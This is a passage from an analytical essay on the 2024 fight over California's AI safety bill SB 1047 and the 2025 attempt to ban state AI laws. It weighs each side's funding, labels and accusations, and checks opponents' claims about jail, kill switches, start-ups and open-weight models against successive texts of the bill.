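His last point is that the doomers will claim the support of most prominent scientists, when the scientists who agree with them are really "an infinitesimal minority". Katja Grace and colleagues had published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that January. Between 38 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a one-in-ten chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and Grace's organisation, AI Impacts,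 has received money from effective-altruist donors. Giving a one-in-ten chance is also far from thinking that AI will probably kill everyone. Even so, those answers are hard to reconcile with his claim of an infinitesimal minority.

In the same weeks, Andrew Ng criticised the text of the bill. He argued in his newsletter of 5 June, The Batch (2024), that its definition of a "hazardous capability" was unreasonable and could make the builders of large models liable for other people's misuse. In a news report that Low (2024) reposted on his blog, he also said that anyone who wanted rules to stifle innovation "could hardly do better". LeCun warned in June that without open-source AI there would be no start-ups in the field and no academic research on large models. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, reproduced a post of 12 July in which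 LeCun recommended Ng's case against the regulation and called it "ignominious", an insult to the bill rather than to its supporters.

### The sponsors' money

In summer 2024, someone posted a list of organisations that supported SB 1047 and had links to effective altruism, some of which had received money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). His reply didn't address the bill, but Y Combinator had separately argued against it.

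He was right about some of the money. Goldman notes that Open Philanthropy supported the Center for AI Safety. The newsletter From the New World, which campaigned against SB 1047, went further and warned that California might fall to an "extreme ideology" funded by Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy. FTX had paid the Center about $6.5 million in 2022, according to its bankruptcy lawyers. But by the time Wiener introduced the bill, FTX had been bankrupt for over a year and Bankman-Fried was in jail.

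The charge about funding doesn't show that anyone stood to gain. Donors usually give to people who already agree with them, and a foundation earns nothing when a safety bill passes. If anything, "extreme ideology" implies that the sponsors were sincere, which makes them Baptists in Yandle's terms. An opponent who also wants to call them bootleggers needs other evidence. There was a little, since Tallinn and Moskovitz had both invested in Anthropic in 2021 and a rule that hurt its rivals might have enriched them. But Anthropic didn't welcome the bill, as it should have if that had been the plan. Dario Amodei said in June that such regulation was premature, and the company asked for extensive changes. It decided that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" only after Wiener had amended it.

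The label "EA" also didn't fit the whole coalition. Economic Security Project Action backed the bill for the public computing cluster it proposed. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it too, apparently because its members worried about AI copying their voices and taking their jobs. Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, although his company xAI would have had to comply with it.

The charge against Hendrycks personally had more substance. In July he and three co-founders launched Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for assessing the risks of AI systems. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits of the largest models, so the bill could have brought Gray Swan customers. Hendrycks was in nearly the same position as the invented bridge engineer with the inspection company, and legislators had good reason to ask him about it. After critics raised the conflict, he gave up his stake. Astral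 Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that he gave away about $20 million in AI company equity and calls the critics "trolls". That word is unfair because they had found a real conflict of interest, and his response suggests he agreed that it was one.

Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan is weak evidence about why he supported the bill. He had organised the extinction statement more than a year before the company launched, and he kept campaigning after giving up his shares. The stake also had no bearing on any argument that legislators could check by reading the bill. Hendrycks told TechCrunch that he had divested to send a clear signal, and he invited the billionaire investors who opposed the bill to do the same if their motives were pure.

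### The opponents' money

Andreessen Horowitz presented itself as the defender of "little tech", though it held shares in OpenAI and Facebook as well as in many start-ups, and Marc Andreessen sat on the board of Facebook's parent, Meta. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), an article in The Nation, called this preposterous because the bill applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Lovely is right that few start-ups would have had to comply. But start-ups that build on other companies' published models could still lose if those companies stopped publishing. The firm said it feared this, and its investments gave it reason both to fear it and to exaggerate the risk.

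The best-known academic opponent had a stake too. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", wrote in Fortune in August that the bill's kill switch would "devastate the open-source community". Andreessen Horowitz had recently backed her start-up, which investors valued at about $1 billion, and Lovely notes that Fortune did not mention the investment. Readers could check her claim about the kill switch against the bill without knowing about the start-up, but legislators who relied on her standing should have known who was funding her company. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, cited the article in her statement against SB 1047 and described Li as "viewed as California's top AI academic".

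Yoshua Bengio answered Li in the same magazine on 15 August (Bengio 2024). He agreed that AI needs a "moonshot mentality" and that federal rules would be better than state ones, but argued that Congress was gridlocked and that a moonshot needs safety protocols. He said that companies would not put safety first while the profits were so large, but he said nothing about Li's own interests.

Meta had a stake in SB 1047 because it released the weights of its models openly. The bill covered derivatives of the largest models as well as the originals, and Carnegie Endowment (2024) puts the threshold for a modified version at $10 million of fine-tuning. A company that let outsiders modify its models therefore had more to worry about than one that kept them on its own servers. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in June that "Meta will be fine" and that start-ups would suffer. Meta lobbied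 hard against the bill, which suggests that its executives were more worried than his remark implied. Meta's stake doesn't make LeCun's prediction about start-ups wrong, and he had argued for open research for years, much as Hendrycks had argued for safety rules before he owned part of a safety company.

Hendrycks made a broader charge when he told Bloomberg that venture capitalists would probably oppose the bill "irrespective of its content". If legislators believed that, they could ignore every objection from an investor without reading it. He gave no evidence that the investors were indifferent to the content, and several of their complaints were about particular clauses. He also argued that most companies already tested their models because of Biden's executive order, and that the bill would only make this law. That was partly right. The order made developers report the results of safety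 tests, but it did not require them to run any.

Many opponents also said that the bill was a plot by the big AI companies to capture their regulators, as Andreessen and LeCun had said of the calls for licensing in 2023. By late August OpenAI, Google and Meta had all publicly opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten says that this proved the opponents "exactly wrong". It nearly does, since companies rarely fight a rule that they have designed to protect themselves. Anthropic and xAI ended up in favour, but both were smaller than the companies that opponents said the bill would entrench.

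### Accusations of lying

In early July, Wiener replied publicly to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" by Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. A few days later he told Goldman, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is", and compared the two camps to the Jets and the Sharks, the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. Goldman thought this made a serious dispute sound like a turf war. Wiener also praised some industry lobbyists as constructive and said he had accepted some of their amendments. Someone who worked on the bill told The Nation that he had lost many political relationships because of the fight.

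Wiener had called the statements inaccurate, but on 15 August Lovely wrote that Andreessen Horowitz's founders and partners had "brazenly lied", which is a claim about what they knew. His best example is their statement that developers would have to certify that their models "cannot be used to cause harm". The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and said explicitly that this did not mean certainty, so the statement was wrong, and a firm with lawyers had little excuse for it. His other example is weaker. The firm said that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, and Lovely answers that Wiener never meant it to apply to open models and had amended the bill to make this clear. If the bill needed that amendment, opponents could have honestly misread the earlier version. Lovely doesn't show that anyone at the firm knew its statements were false, and Jeffries hadn't shown this about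 Hendrycks either when he made a rather similar accusation.

Lovely also accused the AI companies of hypocrisy because their leaders had asked for regulation and then opposed it. This is the circumstantial type of attack, and it works better against some companies than others. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in 2023, so he could hold both views without contradiction. Lovely replies that Congress was not going to act. That point is more useful to a legislator than the charge of hypocrisy because it bears on what would happen if California waited.

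Supporters sometimes described the other side's claims carelessly. In the spring, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* joked that people on Twitter were claiming the bill would ban "all technology more complicated than a toaster". The joke was fair in that it reflected a real pattern of exaggeration, and Alexander referred readers to a detailed analysis by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. But the joke left out objections to clauses that Wiener later changed.

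### LeCun and the laboratory employees

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other AI companies urged Newsom in a letter to sign it. They warned of "severe risks" from powerful models, such as easier access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. Geoffrey Hinton endorsed the letter. The next day, LeCun wrote that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. He blamed "inexperience, naïveté on how difficult the next steps in AI will be" and wild overestimates of their employers' lead, as VentureBeat reported.

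One of LeCun's two claims, about the next steps, is a forecast based on his long-standing view that language models will run into limits. It matters because the letter's case depended on dangerous capabilities arriving fairly soon. The same month, OpenAI released its o1-preview model and reported that it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, enough for a "medium" rating on the company's own scale. OpenAI added that the model did not enable people without laboratory skills to make one. Outsiders had to take some of this on trust because OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the evidence supports the employees more than it supports LeCun.

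LeCun's other claim, that the bill's supporters were wrong because they were inexperienced and overrated their employers' lead, holds up less well. Inexperience could explain a mistake by a new recruit, but not by Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, or by Bengio, who also backed the bill. Many of the employees had used their companies' unreleased models, which gave them information that LeCun, at a rival firm, did not have. People who work at a laboratory may well overrate its lead, but that would be an honest mistake. Signing the letter also went against their financial interests, since OpenAI and Google were both fighting the bill and some of the signatories still worked there.

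### After the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The next day Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, said in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the companies' "furious lobbying" could reasonably mean only that they wanted to be "accountable to no one". The companies had lobbied hard, but they had given other reasons for opposing the bill, including a preference for federal law, and some of those reasons are reasonable whether or not they were sincere.

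Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, opened with "We won!" and thanked Tan, LeCun, Li, Andreessen and Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, among others. He repeated his main argument, that lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself. This is a serious position, but a terrorist who adapts a model for a weapon will not follow rules about uses. Ng also wrote that "some segments of society" had incentives to pass bad laws and were using "science fiction narratives" to do it. That label is convenient because it lets a speaker dismiss a forecast without estimating how likely it is. He added that such laws leave room for lobbying that enriches a few people, but he did not name them. Ng and several of the people he thanked ran funds that invest in AI.

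Alexander was harsher than either of them. He called Andreessen Horowitz's campaign "dishonest" and used an obscenity for Newsom's explanation of the veto. He also guessed that the governor owed favours to the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help him survive a recall vote in 2021. In the same post he quoted an opponent, the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the AI safety movement "a long-term friend" of people who want technology to go well. Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and California passed versions of the last two in SB 53 a year later.

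### The four questions applied

The table below lists the main statements in date order. In the last column, "interest" means something the speaker's target stood to gain, and "motive" means evidence that the target acted because of that interest.

| Statement | Anything about the bill or the risk? | Accurate? | Argued elsewhere? | Evidence for the motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffries: Hendrycks is "incredibly dangerous" and lying | Yes, the shutdown duty | Disputed; Wiener later amended it | Yes | None that he lied |
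| LeCun: "The Doomer's Delusion" | Yes, loosely | Partly; the bill had a shutdown duty but no ban on open source | Yes | None; names nobody |
| From the New World: "extreme ideology" | Little | Right about Open Philanthropy, out of date about FTX | Yes | Funding, but no gain |
| Tan: "EA just doing EA things" | No | Nothing to check | Yes, through Y Combinator | Funding for some groups, but no gain |
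| Critics: Hendrycks would profit from audits | Yes | Yes, until he gave up his stake | Some did | Interest yes, motive no |
| Hendrycks: investors object "irrespective of its content" | Yes, in the same interview | Partly; the federal order required reports, not tests | Yes | Interest yes, indifference no |
| Lovely: investors "brazenly lied" | Yes, with quotations | Yes on certification, less so on shutdown | Yes, in the same article | Interest yes, intent no |
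| LeCun: "inexperience, naïveté" | Yes, a forecast | Early evidence leaned against him | Yes | None that fits Hinton |
| Aguirre: "accountable to no one" | Little | Other readings were reasonable | Yes | Lobbying yes, motive no |
| Ng: "science fiction narratives" and incentives | Yes, regulate uses | A matter of judgement | Yes | None; names nobody |
| Alexander: Newsom repaid a donor | Yes, on the reasons for the veto | Donation yes, favour unproven | Yes | Interest yes, motive no |

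## 2024: what opponents said SB 1047 would do, checked against the bill

Wiener and his colleagues amended SB 1047 at least nine times between March and August 2024, so a claim about it that was true in April could be false by the summer. Its main requirements hardly changed. Before training a very large model, a developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and have a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a crime the model committed largely on its own. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

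The table compares three versions of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024): the bill as it stood on 16 April, the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) considered on 18 June, and the text that the Legislature passed at the end of August. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further. A derivative was an altered or unaltered copy of a covered model.

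| | 16 April | 18 June | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations, or performance like that of such a model in 2024 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Same as June |
| Who answers for a fine-tuned copy | The original developer | The fine-tuner above 3 × 10^25 operations, otherwise the original developer | The fine-tuner above 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, otherwise the original developer |
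| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance", with an exemption for models that the developer judged safe | "Reasonable assurance", no exemption | "Reasonable care" |
| Shutdown duty | The model and all copies | The model, and any derivatives the developer controls | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
| Yearly certificate | Under penalty of perjury | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement, no perjury clause |
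| Highest civil penalty | 10% of development cost, 30% for later violations | Same as April | The same shares of computing cost, and only after harm or an imminent risk |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The same, under a five-member board | An existing state agency, with a nine-member board |

### Jail

In June, Y Combinator organised a letter against the bill, signed by more than 140 people whom Geek News Central (2024) described as founders of AI start-ups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* quotes the letter's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

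The letter was referring to a real clause, which would have required the developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The certificate had to describe the harms the model might cause and the risk that the safety plan would fail to prevent them. But perjury is a deliberate lie under oath, so an officer who signed a mistaken certificate because they failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed a crime.

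Wiener (2024) made this point on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* and called the claim "categorically false". He had already explained it on 20 May in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), a month before Y Combinator's letter came out.

Andreessen Horowitz had made a narrower claim, that the bill would create civil and "in some cases criminal" liability. That was literally true, since an officer who lied could face prosecution. In the firm's 14-page reply to Wiener on 2 August (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), chief legal officer Jaikumar Ramaswamy conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury. He objected that officers would have to swear to guesses about how bad a harm might be, so their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk and the state would learn very little from the certificates. This is a sensible criticism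 of the clause, but a much weaker one than the claim that failing to anticipate misuse could lead to jail.

Y Combinator misread the perjury clause, so its version of the jail claim was false even before Wiener dropped the clause on 15 August. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, lists that day's changes and notes that the existing law on false documents would still apply. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, later counted the jail claim among several misrepresentations of the bill.

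### Certifying that a model can do no harm

Andreessen Horowitz's statement that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm was also wrong, but someone might have drawn it from the April text. Under that version, a developer could avoid most of the duties by certifying, before training began, that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", and it was right, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

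The exemption was optional, however. A developer that could not claim it could still train the model if it took the precautions in the rest of the bill. Wiener wrote in May that developers did not have to reduce risk to zero, which "would be impossible". In June the Assembly committee amended the bill to remove the exemption, and its staff quoted the Chamber's argument as a reason.

Ramaswamy complained in August that the bill's only guidance on "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty", so developers would have to guess how much less than certainty was enough. His complaint was fair, but it contradicted his firm's earlier claim. On 15 August Wiener replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", the standard courts use in ordinary negligence cases, and listed what a court should consider, such as how a developer's safety plan compared with those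 of similar companies. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought the day's changes weakened the bill.

### The shutdown duty and open-weight models

The critics' case against the "kill switch" was stronger, at least in the spring. The April text defined a full shutdown as stopping a model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person", and it defined "person" as any individual, company or other group. A cautious lawyer could therefore conclude that a developer had to be able to switch off a copy on a stranger's laptop, which is impossible once the weights are public.

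Wiener wrote on 20 May that the duty covered only models still in the original developer's possession, and that his office had "deliberately crafted" it that way. The April definition did not include that limit, though he may have intended it to. Two rounds of changes in June narrowed the wording, and on 1 July he said it was now "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left its developer's possession.

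Ramaswamy replied that it was still not clear. The new definition covered the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", so the condition about control applied only to derivatives. He was right about the wording, but his conclusion that developers would have to control every covered model went too far. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the copy on the stranger's laptop was already outside the duty. Lawmakers still added the missing words about control before the final votes.

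Four days after Ramaswamy's letter, Fei-Fei Li argued in Fortune that the kill switch would make programmers hesitate to build on a model that someone else might shut down. Her worry fits the April text much better than the version current when she wrote. Garrison Lovely called her claims false in *Lies and deception*, and that was roughly right about the August version. Li also worried about universities. They would have had no duties unless they trained a model costing over $100 million, but their researchers depend on companies publishing weights.

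The duties for derivative models were a bigger problem for open-weight developers than the shutdown clause. From June, the bill made the original developer responsible for altered copies unless someone had put at least 3 × 10^25 operations into fine-tuning them. The Assembly committee's staff wrote of this duty, "It is not clear that this is possible." They cited leaked and unconfirmed figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI's guidance was that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples could change a model's behaviour. The staff estimated that those examples would contain about 200,000 tokens, 65 million times less text than GPT-4's reported training data. A stranger could strip out a model's safeguards very cheaply, and its original developer would still be responsible for the result.

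The August amendments narrowed developers' liability to harms their own model had caused or "materially enabled". But a company still could not publish a model if there was an unreasonable risk that an altered copy would help someone cause a catastrophe. No safeguard is sure to survive once the weights are published, so a developer whose tests found that a model could really help build a weapon would probably have had to keep the weights private. Supporters would say this was the purpose of the bill.

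The claim that the bill would end open-source AI was false. Wiener said in July that no publicly released model, open or closed, had reached 10^26 operations. Opponents could more accurately have said that the bill might stop companies from publishing the weights of the largest and most dangerous future models.

### Start-ups

The founders had a good reason to worry until June. The April text set no minimum training cost and covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Training gets cheaper every year, so a small company might have matched that performance within a few years on a modest budget. In his May letter, Wiener put the cost of training such a model "today" at $100 million, but that figure was not yet in the bill. He acknowledged that people had raised the problem in good faith, and by early June the bill had a $100 million minimum.

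Y Combinator's letter, sent after that change, still said courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software", and gave Google's search algorithm as an example of what it might cover. The bill defined artificial intelligence broadly, but it covered only models that passed both the compute threshold and the cost threshold, and ordinary software falls far below both.

Ramaswamy called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", partly because many start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of computing for one training run, not to investment in a company. He also said three existing models had passed the 3 × 10^25 threshold, or probably had: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4. But that threshold applied to the computation used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered. If Wiener was right about the largest released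 models, there were no covered models to fine-tune.

Ramaswamy's claim that anyone who "modifies it in any way will be subject to the law" was wrong too, because the definition of a developer excluded anyone below the fine-tuning threshold. He was right that this threshold had no minimum cost. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million. That cost would fall over time, and from 2027 the new regulator could also have lowered the number of operations. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum that no agency could change.

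Ramaswamy also warned that a court might order a developer to shut down a model, suddenly cutting off start-ups that relied on it. The final text no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion as remedies, although courts could still issue injunctions.

### Leaving California

Y Combinator's letter predicted that companies would leave California because developers elsewhere would be "free from this burden". Wiener answered that the bill, like the state's privacy laws, applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based. He also dismissed Miami and Austin as rival centres of new technology.

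Ramaswamy pointed out that nothing in the bill mentioned doing business in California, and the final text doesn't mention it either. This was a gap in the drafting, and Wiener had described a clause he wanted but had not written. But the gap doesn't show that a company could have escaped the bill by moving to Texas. The text had no exemption for out-of-state developers, so a court would have had to decide whether it covered a developer in Austin who sold a model to Californians. Ramaswamy also argued that the bill burdened interstate commerce so heavily that it was unconstitutional, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that companies could avoid it by leaving California.

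As evidence that companies might leave, he cited the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023, and the decisions of Tesla and others to move their headquarters. This evidence shows that companies do leave California, but it predates SB 1047 and doesn't concern safety testing. A better example was Meta's decision not to release an AI model in Europe because of the rules there. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California cited it in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) posted on their website, to argue that the danger of companies withholding models from the state was "not entirely speculative". A company can avoid a state's law more easily by not selling there than by moving its office, but it would lose access to what Wiener called the fifth-largest economy in the world. The bill never took effect, so nobody can say what the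 developers would have done.

### What the two letters answered

The two sides came closest to a proper argument in Wiener's letter of 1 July and Ramaswamy's of 2 August. Wiener replied to specific sentences about jail, liability, relocation, ordinary software and the kill switch. He also addressed Y Combinator's objection that a count of operations might be a poor measure of how dangerous future models are. He wrote that he could understand this concern, and explained that the regulator could change the threshold from 2027.

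Wiener also made a mistake about liability. He told the firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The June text did not limit civil penalties this way, so a developer could have owed 10 per cent of a model's development cost for a violation that hurt no one. Lawmakers limited the penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk only in August, after he had made this claim.

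Ramaswamy answered nearly all of Wiener's points and cited sections of the bill. Wiener had said that the large laboratories had already promised the White House to carry out this kind of testing, but Ramaswamy did not mention those promises. Wiener had also asked both firms for a detailed alternative, but the reply has no draft amendments. It also says very little about how likely a catastrophe is. Ramaswamy wrote that federal law already forbids people to make biological weapons. Andreessen made the same argument in 2023, and it has the same weakness, which is that prosecutors act after the harm.

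On liability, he argued that contracts usually prevent users from suing over economic losses. But victims of a biological weapon would suffer more than economic losses, and most would never have signed a contract with the developer.

In this exchange, the investors complained of being labelled. Ramaswamy objected to Wiener's "characterization of us as fearmongers". Wiener had not used that word in his July letter, but he had called the jail claim a "scare tactic".

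Within four weeks the bill had changed on many of the points in Ramaswamy's letter. The perjury clause, the undefined "reasonable assurance" and the Frontier Model Division were gone, and safety plans were exempt from public records requests, which he had said competitors could use to obtain trade secrets. His letter may not have caused these changes, since other people had asked for several of them. Martin Casado of the same firm dismissed the amendments as "window dressing", SC Media reported, although they changed many of the provisions that Ramaswamy, the firm's lawyer, had complained about.

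### Anthropic's amendments

In July, Anthropic wrote to the legislature that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It mainly wanted the state to punish companies for the results of poor safety work instead of enforcing detailed rules before anything had gone wrong. It also asked lawmakers to scrap the Frontier Model Division. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* cites a TechCrunch report that many of the August amendments came after Anthropic's suggestions, though lawmakers did not accept every suggestion. Wiener said in Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* that he believed he had dealt with the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others in the industry.

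The record doesn't quite prove that proposing amendments worked better than raising alarm. Wiener removed the perjury clause, the provision founders feared most after Y Combinator's letter, and false claims about it may have put pressure on him. Anthropic also had an advantage over the investors, since its support would show that a company subject to the bill could accept it.

### The veto message

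The Assembly passed the final text by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Despite the amendments, the National Venture Capital Association, a trade group for investment firms, still asked the governor to veto the bill on 12 September (*Request for Veto*, 2024).

Newsom's main objection in his veto message of 29 September was that the bill chose its targets by cost and computation instead of a system's actual risks. He wrote that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He also warned of a false sense of security and wrote that rules had to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

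Newsom's veto message repeated none of the five claims examined above: jail, impossible certificates, a kill switch, start-ups caught by accident and companies leaving the state. He did say that the bill might hold back innovation. At a San Francisco conference 12 days earlier, he had also expressed concern about a chilling effect on open-source developers, so that argument may have influenced him. He did not use the labels either. He called the bill "well-intentioned", agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and rejected the view that California had no role. He demanded better proof when he called for "empirical evidence", which is perhaps a politer version of the charge of science fiction, but he did not criticise the supporters' character.

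Newsom's objection is closest to Y Combinator's least quoted point, that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, and to Andrew Ng's view that lawmakers should regulate uses. The argument is serious, and the bill only partly addressed it. A state agency could revise the number of operations every year from 2027, but it could not lower the $100 million minimum training cost. The Assembly committee's staff had warned in June that cheaper training might one day make that figure a problem. Wiener had added the minimum to reassure start-ups, but it made Newsom's criticism harder to answer. Covering small but dangerous models would have met the governor's objection, but it would also have applied the bill to more of the companies that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz said they were protecting.

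## January to September 2025: the state-law moratorium and California's SB 53

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He said it would be won by building, and gave power plants and chip factories as examples (The Washington Times, 2025).

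"Hand-wringing" is a fairly mild label, but it describes people who worry and do nothing, which doesn't fit people who had spent a year drafting and amending a bill. Vance softened it by adding that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window" (quoted in Hodges (2025), *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He also said that when a very large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the company. This is the charge of regulatory capture in its most useful form, because a legislator can ask the same question about any bill. He was less careful about jobs, stating as fact his forecast that AI "will never replace human beings" and saying that industry leaders who talk about replacing workers "miss the point" (quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*).

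### Sacks on doomers and their funders

In the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*, from the end of May, David Sacks and his three co-hosts, all investors, spent about half an hour on what Sacks saw as a network behind AI safety policy. He granted that the concerns were legitimate and that there was some risk of a superintelligence growing beyond human control. But he said that people were hyping these concerns "to a level that there's simply no evidence for", and that they had an agenda he called "global compute governance", meaning national and then international control of the chips that AI needs.

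He named effective altruism, former Biden officials and Anthropic as the three centres of this network. He called the safety groups an "elaborate network of front organizations" funded by a "hardcore leftist", Dustin Moskovitz. He called the people behind the ideology "Trump haters" and said they needed to be "Loomered", a reference to Laura Loomer, an activist who had urged Trump that spring to dismiss national security staff she thought disloyal. He worked in the White House, and he was proposing to remove these people from influence as well as labelling them.

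Some of Sacks's facts were right. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, had paid for many of the groups. Two senior Biden officials on AI, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, had gone to work for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. But Sacks said that Karnofsky "doles out all the money", when Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. Sacks also left out Anthropic's Republican policy staff, two of whom appear in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* (Albergotti, 2025).

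"Front" is the wrong word for groups whose main funder publishes its grants. Sacks's complaint about redundancy, that the same few people appear under many logos, is more reasonable. A senator who hears the same warning from ten organisations may think they reached it independently, so she should know if they share a funder. She would then give less weight to their number, though the shared funding wouldn't show whether the warning is correct.

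One of Sacks's co-hosts, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, said that Anthropic's safety warnings tended to coincide with its fundraising, and called this a "very smart business strategy". Anthropic raises money almost every year and talks about safety constantly, so the two would coincide even if they were unconnected. Sacks rejected the suggestion that Anthropic believed in the danger only when it needed money. "I think they believe it all the time," he said, which makes them Baptists in Yandle's terms.

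Sacks also argued that rules which removed every trace of extinction risk would make China more likely to win the AI race. He put the risk of China winning at perhaps 30 per cent and the risk of extinction much lower. His argument depends on how much a given rule slows American companies. In June he told a conference that China was three to six months behind, according to CIO Dive. A rule that delayed every American release by half a year could therefore erase the lead, but a duty to publish a safety plan is unlikely to delay releases by more than a few weeks.

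Sacks was careless with his opponents' claims. He said Amodei had forecast the loss of half of all white-collar jobs within two years, but Amodei's forecast covered only entry-level white-collar jobs and gave a range of one to five years. Sacks also said, without giving a source, that an early Anthropic example of a chatbot helping a bioterrorist had been "discredited". Newer evidence had appeared a week before the podcast, when Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because its tests could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Outsiders largely had to trust Anthropic's account of those tests, but in June a group of experts convened by Governor Newsom also concluded that the evidence of such risks had grown.

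At the June conference Sacks said the "doomer cult, or mentality, or whatever you want to call it" had captured many minds, and gave as his example 1,000 bills in state legislatures. He was mostly wrong about the bills. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025), the dozens of state laws already in place dealt with such things as deepfakes, artists' rights and discrimination by algorithms, which legislators can care about without having any opinion about human extinction.

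### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans targeted the 1,000 bills with a measure they put into Trump's tax and spending bill in May. It would have barred states for ten years from "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating artificial intelligence models" (quoted in Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*).

Republican leaders chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Everything in such a bill has to affect federal money, so Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the ban on state AI laws into a condition for broadband subsidies. CIO Dive reported that $500 million in new funding was at stake. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the wording still put the existing $42 billion programme at risk, according to the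 committee's release *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

Supporters of the moratorium argued mainly that companies would struggle to comply with a patchwork of state laws, and that the US had to compete with China. At a hearing in May, Sam Altman told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He also said that making companies get government approval before they release powerful models would be "disastrous", though in 2023 he had asked Congress for a licensing agency. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said a single national standard would help smaller companies most. On the China argument, Speaker Mike Johnson called the measure vital for national security, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce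 secretary, called it essential for staying ahead of America's adversaries.

Both arguments support a federal law more strongly than a moratorium. Sacks wrote on X that the moratorium was the "correct small government position", and that the United States should have a "moderate and innovation-friendly regulatory regime at the federal level". The moratorium did not include such a regime. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, objected that it offered "nothing in return at the federal level".

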